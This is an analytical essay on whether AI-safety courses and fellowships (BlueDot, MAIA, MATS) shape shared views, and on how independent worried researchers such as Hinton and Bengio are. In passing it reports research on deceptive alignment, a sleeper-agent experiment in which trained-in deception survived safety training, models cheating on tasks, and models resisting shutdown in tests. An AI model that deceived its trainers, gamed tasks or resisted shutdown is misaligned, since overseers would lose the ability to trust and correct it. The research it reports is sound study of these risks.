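A computer science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who gets curious about AI safety might begin with MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group. MAIA runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group in which experienced teaching assistants lead small sections through topics such as forecasts of AI progress, threat models and AI policy.

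Next she might take an online course from BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its main course was first called AGI Safety Fundamentals. According to its *About us* page, over 10,000 people have taken its courses, some of which are about biosecurity. She would spend 25 hours on the introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, reading alone and then discussing the texts with about eight others and an AI safety expert.

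That would help her get into the next programme. ML4Good (2026), which runs training camps, looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course. She could then apply for a fellowship, where an established researcher would supervise her for a few months. MATS, one of the best known, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, roughly one for every eighteen applications. Other fellowships are smaller. One analyst found profiles of 218 current and former MATS fellows, compared with 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal.

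If a fellowship goes well, the mentor may recommend the fellow for a job at a nonprofit or on a company's safety team. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Redwood Research among the places where alumni work and describes BlueDot's courses as the main entry point into the field.

In an analysis of 647 fellows from nine programmes, only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1% did another afterwards. This is some evidence that fellows don't all go through the same series of programmes. But it doesn't show how many had read the same introductory syllabus, and separate groups often use the same one. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, describes its curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) recommended an earlier version of BlueDot's curriculum, and the *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is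 another adaptation of it. A student who hears the same arguments from groups in two cities may therefore be hearing them from the same syllabus.

### What the main course assigned, then and now

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, compiled the original syllabus. The edition that began in January 2022 had 27 core readings, not counting an optional introduction to machine learning and a choice of texts on one technique. Paul Christiano was the first author of four of them and Evan Hubinger of three. Bostrom, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, had two each. These five people therefore wrote or led 13 of the 27. Yudkowsky wrote none, although several authors had worked at MIRI, which he co-founded.

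None of the 27 texts argued that catastrophic AI risk is remote or that the idea is confused. Many didn't argue about the risk, since about half the course covered technical methods that a practitioner could accept without being worried about it. The texts on danger were mostly essays and theoretical papers, and they included a chapter of *Superintelligence*.

By 2026 BlueDot had replaced much of this. It revises units at different times, so perhaps no group of participants had exactly the list in the right-hand column.

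| Topic | Early 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How an AI gets the wrong goal | Failures on toy problems, Hubinger's theoretical paper, Bostrom's chapter | A newer introduction to such failures, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, METR's report on leading models that cheat on tasks |
| How a catastrophe could happen | Essays by Christiano and by Muehlhauser and Salamon | AI-assisted coups, gradual loss of human influence, pandemics, attacks on infrastructure |
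| How people can supervise systems more capable than themselves | The original 2018 proposals | Research agendas from AI companies, with experiments as optional reading |
| How to examine and test a model | An introduction to the inner structure of neural networks | Audits for hidden goals, companies' reports on their own models |

The third row shows the change most clearly. One of the 2018 proposals was debate, in which two AI systems argue while a person judges. The early participants read the proposal itself, while BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* now offers papers that tested debate with language models.

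BlueDot Impact's technical course still includes some of the same authors. Holden Karnofsky wrote two of the ten readings in its opening unit, *Unit 1*, and Cotra and Christiano wrote one each. The analysts of the deference survey had grouped these three together because their forecasts depend on similar assumptions. But only Cotra's essay is compulsory among the four. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a core text in 2022, is now optional, and the unit no longer includes Bostrom or Soares.

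When a course replaces essays with experiments, its students share a more reliable source, because other researchers can repeat an experiment and find mistakes in it. But the students still share that source, and the people who run an experiment have often supplied the idea behind it too. Hubinger's 2019 paper introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. In 2024 he led an experiment at Anthropic in which deceptive behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived safety training. MAIA's *Week 3* now uses research of this kind to teach the concept. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception, but it doesn't show whether deception would arise if nobody trained it in. A student who gets both the idea and the evidence from one researcher has less independent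 confirmation than she may think.

### Which objections participants read

BlueDot Impact's current technical course has several critical readings in its core list. *Unit 4* includes *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, and another reading covers problems with training AI on human feedback. Both criticize safety methods, so someone can accept them and become more worried about AI. A reading in *Unit 3* bears more directly on the argument that AI is dangerous. It discusses whether AI models that resisted shutdown in tests were trying to preserve themselves or had received ambiguous instructions.

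BlueDot Impact's advanced course paired Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster with Christiano's reply. The two disagree about a great deal, but both are worried researchers. A participant who read only this exchange could conclude that the serious debate is about how bad things will be.

Ngo's late 2022 edition dealt with more basic doubts through discussion. One prompt was how the hypothesis that people will eventually build transformative AGI could turn out to be false, and how likely that was. In a less open exercise from the same week, participants read the objection that general intelligence is a meaningless concept and its rejection in the next sentence, then had to look for three details that supported the rejection. The newest edition of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has a part called "Examining the objections" in the fourth of its five units, after the unit on how AI could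 cause harm.

### Teaching or selection?

BlueDot followed up with the people who took its 2022 alignment course. It had received 450 applications and accepted 342 people (76%), 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By 2024, 123 of the 342 (36%) did.

The course looks less influential once we count the people who already wanted this career. Of the 105 who entered the field, 85 had said in their applications that they hoped to. BlueDot thinks that most of the other 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course, and that it helped the 85 find good jobs sooner. Even if BlueDot is right, 103 of the 123 were in the field or aiming for it before the first session. BlueDot didn't compare them with the 108 applicants it turned down, some of whom may have entered the field too.

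Selection continues during and after the course. BlueDot Impact calls itself "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers. It also says AGI Strategy is for people who have read some essays and concluded that AI developers have no serious plan for making AGI go well. Such people have already accepted part of the argument.

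None of these figures measures belief, since someone can take a job in AI safety because the research is interesting, or finish the course terrified and keep an unrelated job. A 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact gives the number of people working full time on making AI go well as two or three thousand. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, at least 7,000 of its alumni would be doing something else. Some of those alumni presumably read the same texts and remained unworried, which makes them especially useful for judging how persuasive the texts are.

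Surveys of participants have mostly asked about careers too. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals in which the vast majority of the 61 respondents said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship next. The same analysis also found, in AI Impacts data from 2022, that researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence were more worried about it. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because worried people are more inclined to study them.

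The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of research competitions, offered in a comment on the analysis to share surveys of participants' attitudes before and after an event. Such surveys are more direct evidence of whether participants pick up views, but without a comparison group they can't separate the effect of the event from that of the week's news. Participants may also give the answers they think the organisers want.

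MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. When it asked how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Most reported working in AI safety, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The reported answers don't show whether anyone's view of the risk had changed. The dataset of 647 fellows doesn't show this either, because a public profile can show where someone works but not what they think.

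### What fellows pick up from mentors

A mentor can pass on an assumption without ever arguing for it. Suppose a mentor believes that advanced AI systems will hide their real goals, and gives four fellows projects on detecting hidden goals. None of the projects tests the belief, because each assumes it. After three months, the fellows know a lot about detection and have read one another's drafts, and they may feel that they have established the belief themselves. If one of them becomes a mentor a few years later, they may pass it on in the same way.

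In MATS's summer 2023 programme, reviewers found fellows much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining why the research would help. This fits the idea that fellowships pass on shared views. The following winter, MATS invited fellows to weekly discussions, each about a question on which the priorities of AI safety depend. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* is more openly partisan. Its compiler chose readings that describe ideas he and his colleagues regularly use, and suggested that readers consider whether they agree. This openness helps, although a fellow who hopes for a job or a reference has a reason not to disagree too much.

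Admissions can also bring in people who already think like their mentors. For its empirical track in 2026, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, and cut that half by 40% if the applicant's experience was distant from the research they had applied to do. Someone who would otherwise have scored 8 out of 10 on everything would therefore get 6.4. Mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen them. Relevant experience is a sensible criterion, and the score doesn't measure worry about AI, but it favours people who have already worked on the problem in roughly the mentor's terms.

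Having many mentors limits the effect of any one mentor's errors. Suppose that 40% of the variance in fellows' errors comes from the mentor, 10% from a syllabus everyone has read, and the rest from the fellows themselves. If one person mentored 120 fellows, the fellows would count as about two independent people. With five mentors they would count as 5.4, and with about 100, the number MATS has, they would count as 9.2. Because everyone has read the same syllabus, the figure could not exceed ten even with unlimited mentors and fellows.

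The calculation assumes that the mentors' errors are unrelated apart from the syllabus, which overstates their independence if some of them trained the others. However, MATS now has separate tracks for empirical research, theory, policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure, so its mentors probably start from more varied assumptions than a few people working on one problem would.

### The complaint about university groups

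Some of the sharpest criticism of university groups comes from inside effective altruism. In 2023 a post on the movement's forum led to a long argument about whether groups were steering students towards AI risk when they should have been teaching them to compare causes for themselves. One participant, who was very worried about AI, admitted feeling social pressure to give high estimates of the risk, and feared that they would hold quite different views if they had been around different people. They also saw an incentive problem, because a group can count the AI safety researchers it has produced much more easily than the members who thought carefully and came to their own conclusions.

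Another participant had worked with CFAR, whose workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people open to new ways of thinking. This person had never seen CFAR use that atmosphere to promote a view about AI. They became much more doubtful about the university programme when they heard that student groups were using similar methods to promote a cause. The Stanford organiser's plan to avoid approaching "unaligned" professors also fits the complaint.

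We can't tell from a few people's testimony how common this is. The discussion also contained some evidence against it. According to the worried participant, most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to effective altruism, were fairly sceptical about extinction from AI, so long contact with the movement evidently doesn't convince everyone.

Organisers can reply that every field teaches a canon. Physics lecturers don't give half their course to people who reject relativity, and nobody accuses them of indoctrination. AI safety courses also tell students to think for themselves. In his advanced course, Ngo warned readers not to assume that researchers agree on how useful any line of work is, and encouraged them to develop their own views.

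A course can even correct an error its students picked up elsewhere. One participant in the first round of AGI Safety Fundamentals had assumed, from popular introductions to AI risk, that a superintelligent machine must pursue some large goal. A reading on the course persuaded them that this wasn't logically necessary. When a later edition seemed to take such goals for granted, the participant complained, and Ngo replaced one of the readings.

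I find this reply convincing as a defence of having a reading list, but less convincing about what the list includes. Physicists have tested relativity for a century, whereas nobody can yet test whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. While the main question is still open, students need to read what the best opponents have written themselves. A facilitator who is an AI safety expert may present the objections fairly, but is unlikely to defend them as well as someone who believes them.

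### A study that would settle it

To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, someone would have to decide at random who takes a course. BlueDot could ask every suitable applicant how likely they think a catastrophe is, and why, then admit half of them by lottery and have the others wait six months. An outside team would then ask both halves the same questions, including any dropouts. The difference between the two halves' answers would be the effect of the teaching. To measure selection, the team could compare the applicants' first answers with those of similar students who never applied.

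Suppose the course raised from 50% to 60% the share of people who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The study would need about 400 people in each half to be likely to detect this. BlueDot reports training 3,500 people in 2024, so it could recruit that many. MATS is too small for such a lottery, but over several years it could assign fellows at random among the mentors willing to take them and check whether the fellows' views move towards their mentors'.

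The team would also have to compare more than the averages, because a course could leave the average unchanged and still make people's errors more alike. They could ask both halves to forecast things that will be known within a year, such as AI systems' scores on particular tests, and check whether those who took the course were more often wrong in the same direction. The waiting applicants might read the public parts of the syllabus, so the study would probably underestimate the influence of the readings.

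## Does someone who checked a borrowed argument count as another voice?

If a student finishes an AI safety course worried about AI, whether she counts as another voice depends on whether she would have noticed if the course's argument had been bad. Borrowing the argument doesn't disqualify her, since nearly everyone who believes that germs cause disease borrowed the argument for that too.

### What checking adds

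In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that agreement adds evidence only if it was more likely to occur if the claim is true than if it is false. He gives the example of a guru's followers, who fail this test. They believe whatever the guru believes, so they are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence once a listener has heard him.

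Goldman describes two ways to pass this test. The follower can reach the belief without the guru, as when two people each witness the same accident. Or he can listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections the guru never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. Similarly, Dellsén says in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that an expert can use a colleague's evidence and arguments and still be autonomous, provided she evaluates them herself.

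A careful checker can be worth nearly as much as someone who worked alone. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. Suppose a researcher is right 70% of the time, and a colleague who checks her work catches half her mistakes and never rejects a right answer. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability that she is right from 70% to 82%. Agreement from a colleague who worked alone and is also right 70% of the time would raise it to 84.5%. If the checker catches only one mistake in ten, the likelihood ratio of his agreement falls to 1.1.

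Several checkers are harder to value than one, because their checks may overlap. If five colleagues each independently find a random half of the mistakes, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 32. If all five learned to look in the same places, they miss the same mistakes and the ratio stays at 2. Goldman thinks such overlap is normal, because people who work in one field have usually learned from some of the same experts. But he allows that scientists who regularly criticise one another should be presumed partly independent.

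### Coady's and Lackey's objections

David Coady's objection in *When experts disagree* concerns followers who are good at choosing whom to follow. *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate by Alves and Posselt, explains it with his example of a weather forecast. Someone hears a meteorologist predict a cold day, then meets several sensible people who believe the forecast because they know the meteorologist's record. They would have believed it even if it were wrong, so they fail Goldman's test. Yet their trust is a reason to think the meteorologist is good at the job, and therefore that the day will be cold. On Coady's view, it would be reasonable to side with the majority of climate scientists even if most of them only reflected the views of a few colleagues.

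Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. She distinguishes people who parrot a source from those who depend on it autonomously, by assessing its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing its claims with what they already know. She argues that autonomous followers add support even if their belief rests completely on the source. Parrots add none, but she attributes this to their irrationality, so we don't need a special rule about dependence to explain it.

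Barnett replies with an example about sorting chickens by sex. Millions of people use the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. Even if they are all perfectly rational and each discovered the method alone, their agreement about a particular chicken is worth only one opinion, because anyone who knows the first person's conclusion can predict the rest. Barnett therefore asks how predictable the agreement was beforehand. If we know that a checker never changes an answer, his agreement adds nothing, however carefully he checks.

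This also explains what is right in Coady's example. The listener learns something useful from the fact that sensible people examined the meteorologist's record and approved of it. Once the listener knows that, it makes no difference whether those people also repeat today's forecast.

Coady's objection is weaker for AI risk than for the weather. People who trust a meteorologist can check the forecasts against the weather each day, but nobody has seen Bostrom or Yudkowsky proved right or wrong about an AI catastrophe. It helps somewhat that readers can judge how careful they are and check their predictions about nearer events. People who dismiss the risk because they trust a famous engineer have the same difficulty, since success at building AI systems is not a record of judging their risks correctly.

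### When the reader can examine the argument

Yudkowsky (2007) claims in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that once we fully know an argument, we learn very little more from the authority of the person who made it. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first we should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, we should trust the geologist at most slightly more.

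His explanation uses a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, an expert's opinion is evidence that good arguments exist, and it loses most of its value once we can see the arguments. By the same reasoning, a reader who can judge the case for catastrophic AI risk gains little from knowing how many people accept it or where they learned it.

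Yudkowsky himself limits the claim to readers who can understand the argument, since to anyone else it is just "impressive noises". A good authority is also more likely to know of opposing evidence, which a reader can't discover by studying the evidence presented. In the comments, he names global warming as an exception, because so many observations bear on it that people who check for themselves will do worse than people who choose an authority. Another commenter points out that a published argument is often only a small part of what convinced its author.

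Goldman shows that a novice can't verify many of the premises in an expert's argument and is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can see whether one side keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered. That is some evidence that this side has greater expertise, but a quick and fluent debater can give the same impression.

The case for AI risk looks easier to check than it is, because much of it requires no mathematics. Anyone can understand why a machine might resist being switched off if it needs to stay on to reach its goal. But the argument also depends on what kinds of goals training produces, a technical question that experts dispute, so a reader can follow every sentence and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion is likely.

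### The readers who left

Suppose readers accept an argument 60% of the time if it is sound and 40% of the time if it isn't. Each acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If six people read the argument separately and all accept it, the combined ratio is about 11. If ten read it separately, and six accept it and four don't, the combined ratio is only 2.25. Someone who started at even odds should be 92% confident the argument is sound in the first case and 69% in the second.

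A newcomer to the field usually meets the six who stayed and not the four who left. If fifteen people had read the argument and nine had left, the remaining six would look just as impressive. But the whole group of fifteen would be evidence that the argument is unsound, and the newcomer's confidence in it should fall to 23%.

Acceptances and refusals also needn't have equal weight. That depends on how easily readers accept arguments in general.

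| How often readers accept the argument | Ratio for six acceptances | Ratio for six acceptances and four refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% if sound, 40% if not | 11.4 | 2.25 |
| 90% if sound, 80% if not | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 20% if sound, 10% if not | 64 | 40 |
| 60% either way | 1 | 1 |

We learn little when easily persuaded readers accept an argument and a lot when they reject it. The reverse is true of stubborn readers. Readers who would accept the argument whether it was good or bad tell us nothing about it, even if there are thousands of them. The same applies to critics. Many machine learning researchers distrust abstract arguments about systems nobody has built, and if someone would dismiss any such argument, good or bad, we learn nothing from their rejecting this one.

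These ratios apply only to whether the argument is sound. AI could be dangerous for some other reason, so a reader's refusal to accept the argument is weaker evidence about the danger than about the argument. The ratios also assume that readers judged it separately, so they don't hold for people who discussed the text together in a course.

### How easily do people change their minds?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, Gates asked 86 of the researchers whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, about half said yes, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

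So these researchers weren't a guru's followers, but the replies don't show how well they told good arguments from bad. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed, and someone who was already worried could truthfully report no effect. Some may also have said yes out of politeness. To measure selectiveness directly, an experimenter could give some researchers a sound argument and others the same argument with a deliberate mistake, then compare how many accepted each version.

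Researchers who found both arguments valid tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and those who found the arguments invalid had less-cited work on average. If successful researchers are better at judging arguments, this is indirect evidence that the arguments have some merit. But field-building has concentrated on elite universities, and researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to it, so exposure could also explain the pattern. Gates also compared many variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely.

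Thinking that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually arrive was close to a prerequisite for concern. A researcher who thinks it never will can ignore the rest of the argument without having found a flaw in it, so it would be a mistake to count them as having considered the rest and rejected it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave people much longer to debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast alone and then in teams, with a financial incentive to persuade one another. After months of debate, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was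 0.38%.

The experts weren't a neutral sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' higher estimate may therefore reflect a shared source as well as expertise.

FRI then ran a smaller, more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The typical participant spent around 50 hours on the project. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

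Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups also didn't disagree much about the next few years. The participants looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

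Sceptics changed their views little after spending weeks with worried researchers, which makes it less plausible that contact alone turns people into worried researchers. The worried participants also changed their views little, despite sustained criticism from people outside their usual circles. But students are probably easier to influence than experienced forecasters. FRI also picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually set in their views.

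Careful checking doesn't reliably correct mistakes on this subject. The two groups had discussed the same evidence, and probabilities of 20% and 0.12% can't both be reasonable responses to it. At least one group of capable people therefore kept a badly wrong estimate after around 50 hours with opponents who were trying to change it. Perhaps its members would have kept that estimate whether the opposing arguments were good or bad. In that case, their rejection of those arguments adds no support to the opinion they arrived with. We don't know which group it was, so anyone in either camp who says they have considered the other side deserves only modest extra weight.

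The groups were also closer than those medians suggest. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics had evidently accepted that AI could turn out terribly. They mainly rejected the claim that it would happen this century, so they shouldn't be counted as rejecting the whole argument.

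### A reader who couldn't decide

In 2022 Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist, published an account of how she had tried and failed to form her own view of AI risk. Among other things, she wanted to know what had convinced people who worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety. This was a sensible check, because their expertise didn't come from the field's own courses. She found three such people in the online chat of AGI Safety Fundamentals. They had first heard of AI safety in different ways, including through 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence.

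She left out a fourth person who answered her, because they had taken up AI safety first. That person later said that they hadn't mentioned the book, although they had read it and thought well of it. Hyvärinen agreed that her sample was very anecdotal. It also had the gap described above, because machine learning practitioners who had read *Superintelligence* and been unconvinced were unlikely to be in the chat of an AI safety course. She had found three people who accepted the argument and a source they shared, but she hadn't learned how many people had read the book.

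Hyvärinen is hard to count. In the example of the ten readers, she would be one of the four who left unconvinced, but being undecided isn't the same as finding a flaw. If sound arguments leave as many people undecided as unsound ones do, her indecision isn't evidence either way about AI. It is some evidence that the checking is hard, because she had relevant skills, made a serious attempt, and reported that she still had no view of her own. Some of the people who said in the deference survey that they relied on themselves had probably checked less than she had.

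## Were Hinton, Bengio and other senior scientists independent when they became worried in 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were largely judging for themselves in 2023 when they changed their estimates of how close AI had come to human ability, but they did not discover the idea that AI might cause human extinction. Both had known of that idea for at least eight years before they began to warn about it publicly that spring. They still look like the best independent support that worried researchers have, because they helped to invent the methods behind today's AI systems and neither learned about AI from an AI safety course. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun.

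### Hinton from 2015 to 2023

The clearest early record of Hinton's views is in The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Hinton and Bostrom talked after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and described himself as "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether anyone could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

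By 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves. We can't tell how much Bostrom influenced this view. Earlier on the day Hinton said this, Bostrom had complained that people fall into two camps, one of which thinks the problem is hopeless, and Hinton seems to have borrowed the phrase. But Hinton's reason was closer to Turing's, and many people could arrive at it on their own.

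Hinton had also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting. So had Bengio and LeCun, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and thousands of others. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so signing it is evidence of contact with worried researchers, but not of agreement with them.

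Hinton's opinion of digital computers changed. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models weren't as powerful as the brain. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how he tried to make AI more brainlike in his last years at Google. An ordinary neural network stores the strengths of its connections as numbers, whereas in a brain they are part of the physical tissue. Hinton wanted chips that worked like brain tissue. They might run on 30 watts instead of a megawatt, but nobody could copy what one chip had learned onto another, so taking a chip apart would destroy its knowledge.

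Working on this made Hinton appreciate what digital systems can do. Ten thousand copies of a network can each train on different data, then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their connection strengths. People have to explain things to one another, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. At that speed, reading out the connection strengths of a network with 100 billion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 1,300 years. A link carrying ten billion bits a second would transfer them in under three minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the subject, but the difference in speed is so large that this hardly matters.

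Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving. The news became public on 1 May. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close (Fortune, 2023). He was more cautious with the BBC, saying that as far as he could tell the systems weren't yet more intelligent than us but soon might be (The Christian Science Monitor, *Heed the warning signs*).

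Rothman also reports that when Fox News asked Hinton for an interview, he replied that "Fox News is an oxy moron" and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. Its first answer was only that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that the joke compared Fox News to the addictive drug OxyContin, which astonished him. The story illustrates what impressed Hinton, but the profile gives no date for it. Fox may well have written to him because he was already famous for his warnings, in which case ChatGPT's explanation only confirmed what he already thought.

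By the end of 2023 Hinton had a fuller explanation of why AI might be dangerous. He told Rothman that an effective system needs to be able to set its own subgoals, and that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost anything. Omohundro and Bostrom had made the same claim years before. Hinton could have worked it out himself, since it takes only a few steps of reasoning, but he had discussed AI with Bostrom in 2015, so he can't count as a separate discoverer of it.

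### What Bengio had heard before ChatGPT

Bengio had much closer contact with the older worry. In Obsolete's autumn 2023 interview, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he says he first came across the idea about ten years earlier. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, was already very concerned about it, but Bengio says he didn't pay much attention to the subject.

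In January 2017 Bengio went to the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in California. Conn interviewed him shortly afterwards (*Yoshua Bengio Interview*, 2017), which makes the interview the most reliable record of what he thought at the time. He agreed that he hadn't thought as much about AI safety before the conference, and said he hadn't really known the people who worked on it. A talk by Stuart Russell had inspired him, but he thought speakers had said too little about people misusing AI, because most of them, including Russell, had concentrated on machines that don't do what we meant.

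In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 forum discussion, one participant remembers Bengio as "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier and credits the conference with changing his mind. Another says that Krueger, who ran AI safety meetings at Bengio's institute in Montreal, played a significant role. These are anecdotes from people who were pleased to have Bengio on their side, but they are consistent with the interview.

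Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a July grant of $2.4 million over four years, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal. The foundation had found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own. It let him choose his projects, but expected not to renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research it didn't find promising. It recommended a further $2 million over two years for safety research at the institute.

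In 2019 Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication and wrote an assessment of it. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that he understood Russell's argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but still thought AI research was on a good path. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so he saw little point in designing safety measures for it yet.

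By 2019, Bengio had encountered worries about AI through a student, a conference, a grant and a book, but he still didn't think the problem was urgent. This is strong evidence that contact with worried researchers didn't by itself make him worried. It is also evidence against the charge that the money bought his opinion, because he held the grant for years without sharing his funder's sense of urgency.

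### What ChatGPT changed for Bengio

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Over the next month or two, it impressed him more and more. He concluded that top AI systems had mostly mastered language, which he hadn't expected. Time describes his reaction as "visceral", which sounds more sudden than his own account.

GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had spent years trying to give neural networks this ability and had argued in his papers that current methods lacked something essential for it. Yet OpenAI had probably achieved this progress mainly with more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also been working for over two years on a new training method that might close the remaining gap. He therefore changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and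 20 years, with 90% confidence.

The older worry then became urgent. In the Obsolete interview, he compares this step to adding one and one, because nobody knows how to make such an AI safe and it may come in five years. He read more about AI safety only after he had begun to worry, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio credits Hinton with an important part of his change of mind. In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, Hinton argued that an AI that matched human intelligence would automatically exceed it because of the advantages of digital hardware. But Bengio had already signed an open letter in March asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Hinton's talk can't have started the change. The two men have known each other for decades, though, and may have talked earlier.

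His essay has the usual weakness of a memoir, since he wrote it after changing his mind, and he thanks Krueger, among others, at the end. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which is hard to reconcile with not having paid it much attention. The 2017 interview supports the view that he had paid it little attention.

### Which part is independent?

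The worry combines a judgement about capability, that AI will match or exceed people fairly soon, with one about control, that people may be unable to keep such an AI from doing great harm. Estimating the risk over the next twenty years requires both judgements.

Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving in that time, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. He should put the risk at 2%. If he raises the 10% to 90% because of ChatGPT, his estimate of the risk rises to 18%, although he has learned nothing new about control. If the 20% came from a book and should have been 1%, the right answer was 0.9%. The numbers are invented, but Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in roughly this way.

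| Claim | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| AI is close to human ability | His own judgement, from ChatGPT and his work on hardware | His own judgement, from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his work on reasoning |
| AI at the human level would soon surpass it | His own argument about digital copies | Credits Hinton |
| People may be unable to control it | Believed this by 2015, when he had met Bostrom | Learned the argument from Russell and others |
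| People may use it to do harm | Feared political abuse by 2015 | Raised misuse himself in 2017 |

Goldman's test is whether someone would have rejected a claim if it were false, and Hinton and Bengio both pass it on AI capability. They thought human-level AI was far away while neural networks were bad at most things, even though they had an incentive to promote their field. They changed their minds when the systems improved. AI has become much more capable since 2023, so they were right at least about the direction.

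Hinton and Bengio were looking at the same few systems, but this makes them only slightly less independent. Like the ten people looking out of their windows at the rain, they can see the same thing without sharing an error. They could still share one if, for example, people who have spent their careers on neural networks tend to mistake fluent writing for understanding. If their errors on this question had a correlation of 0.5, the two would count as 1.3 independent people, and at 0.2 they would count as 1.7.

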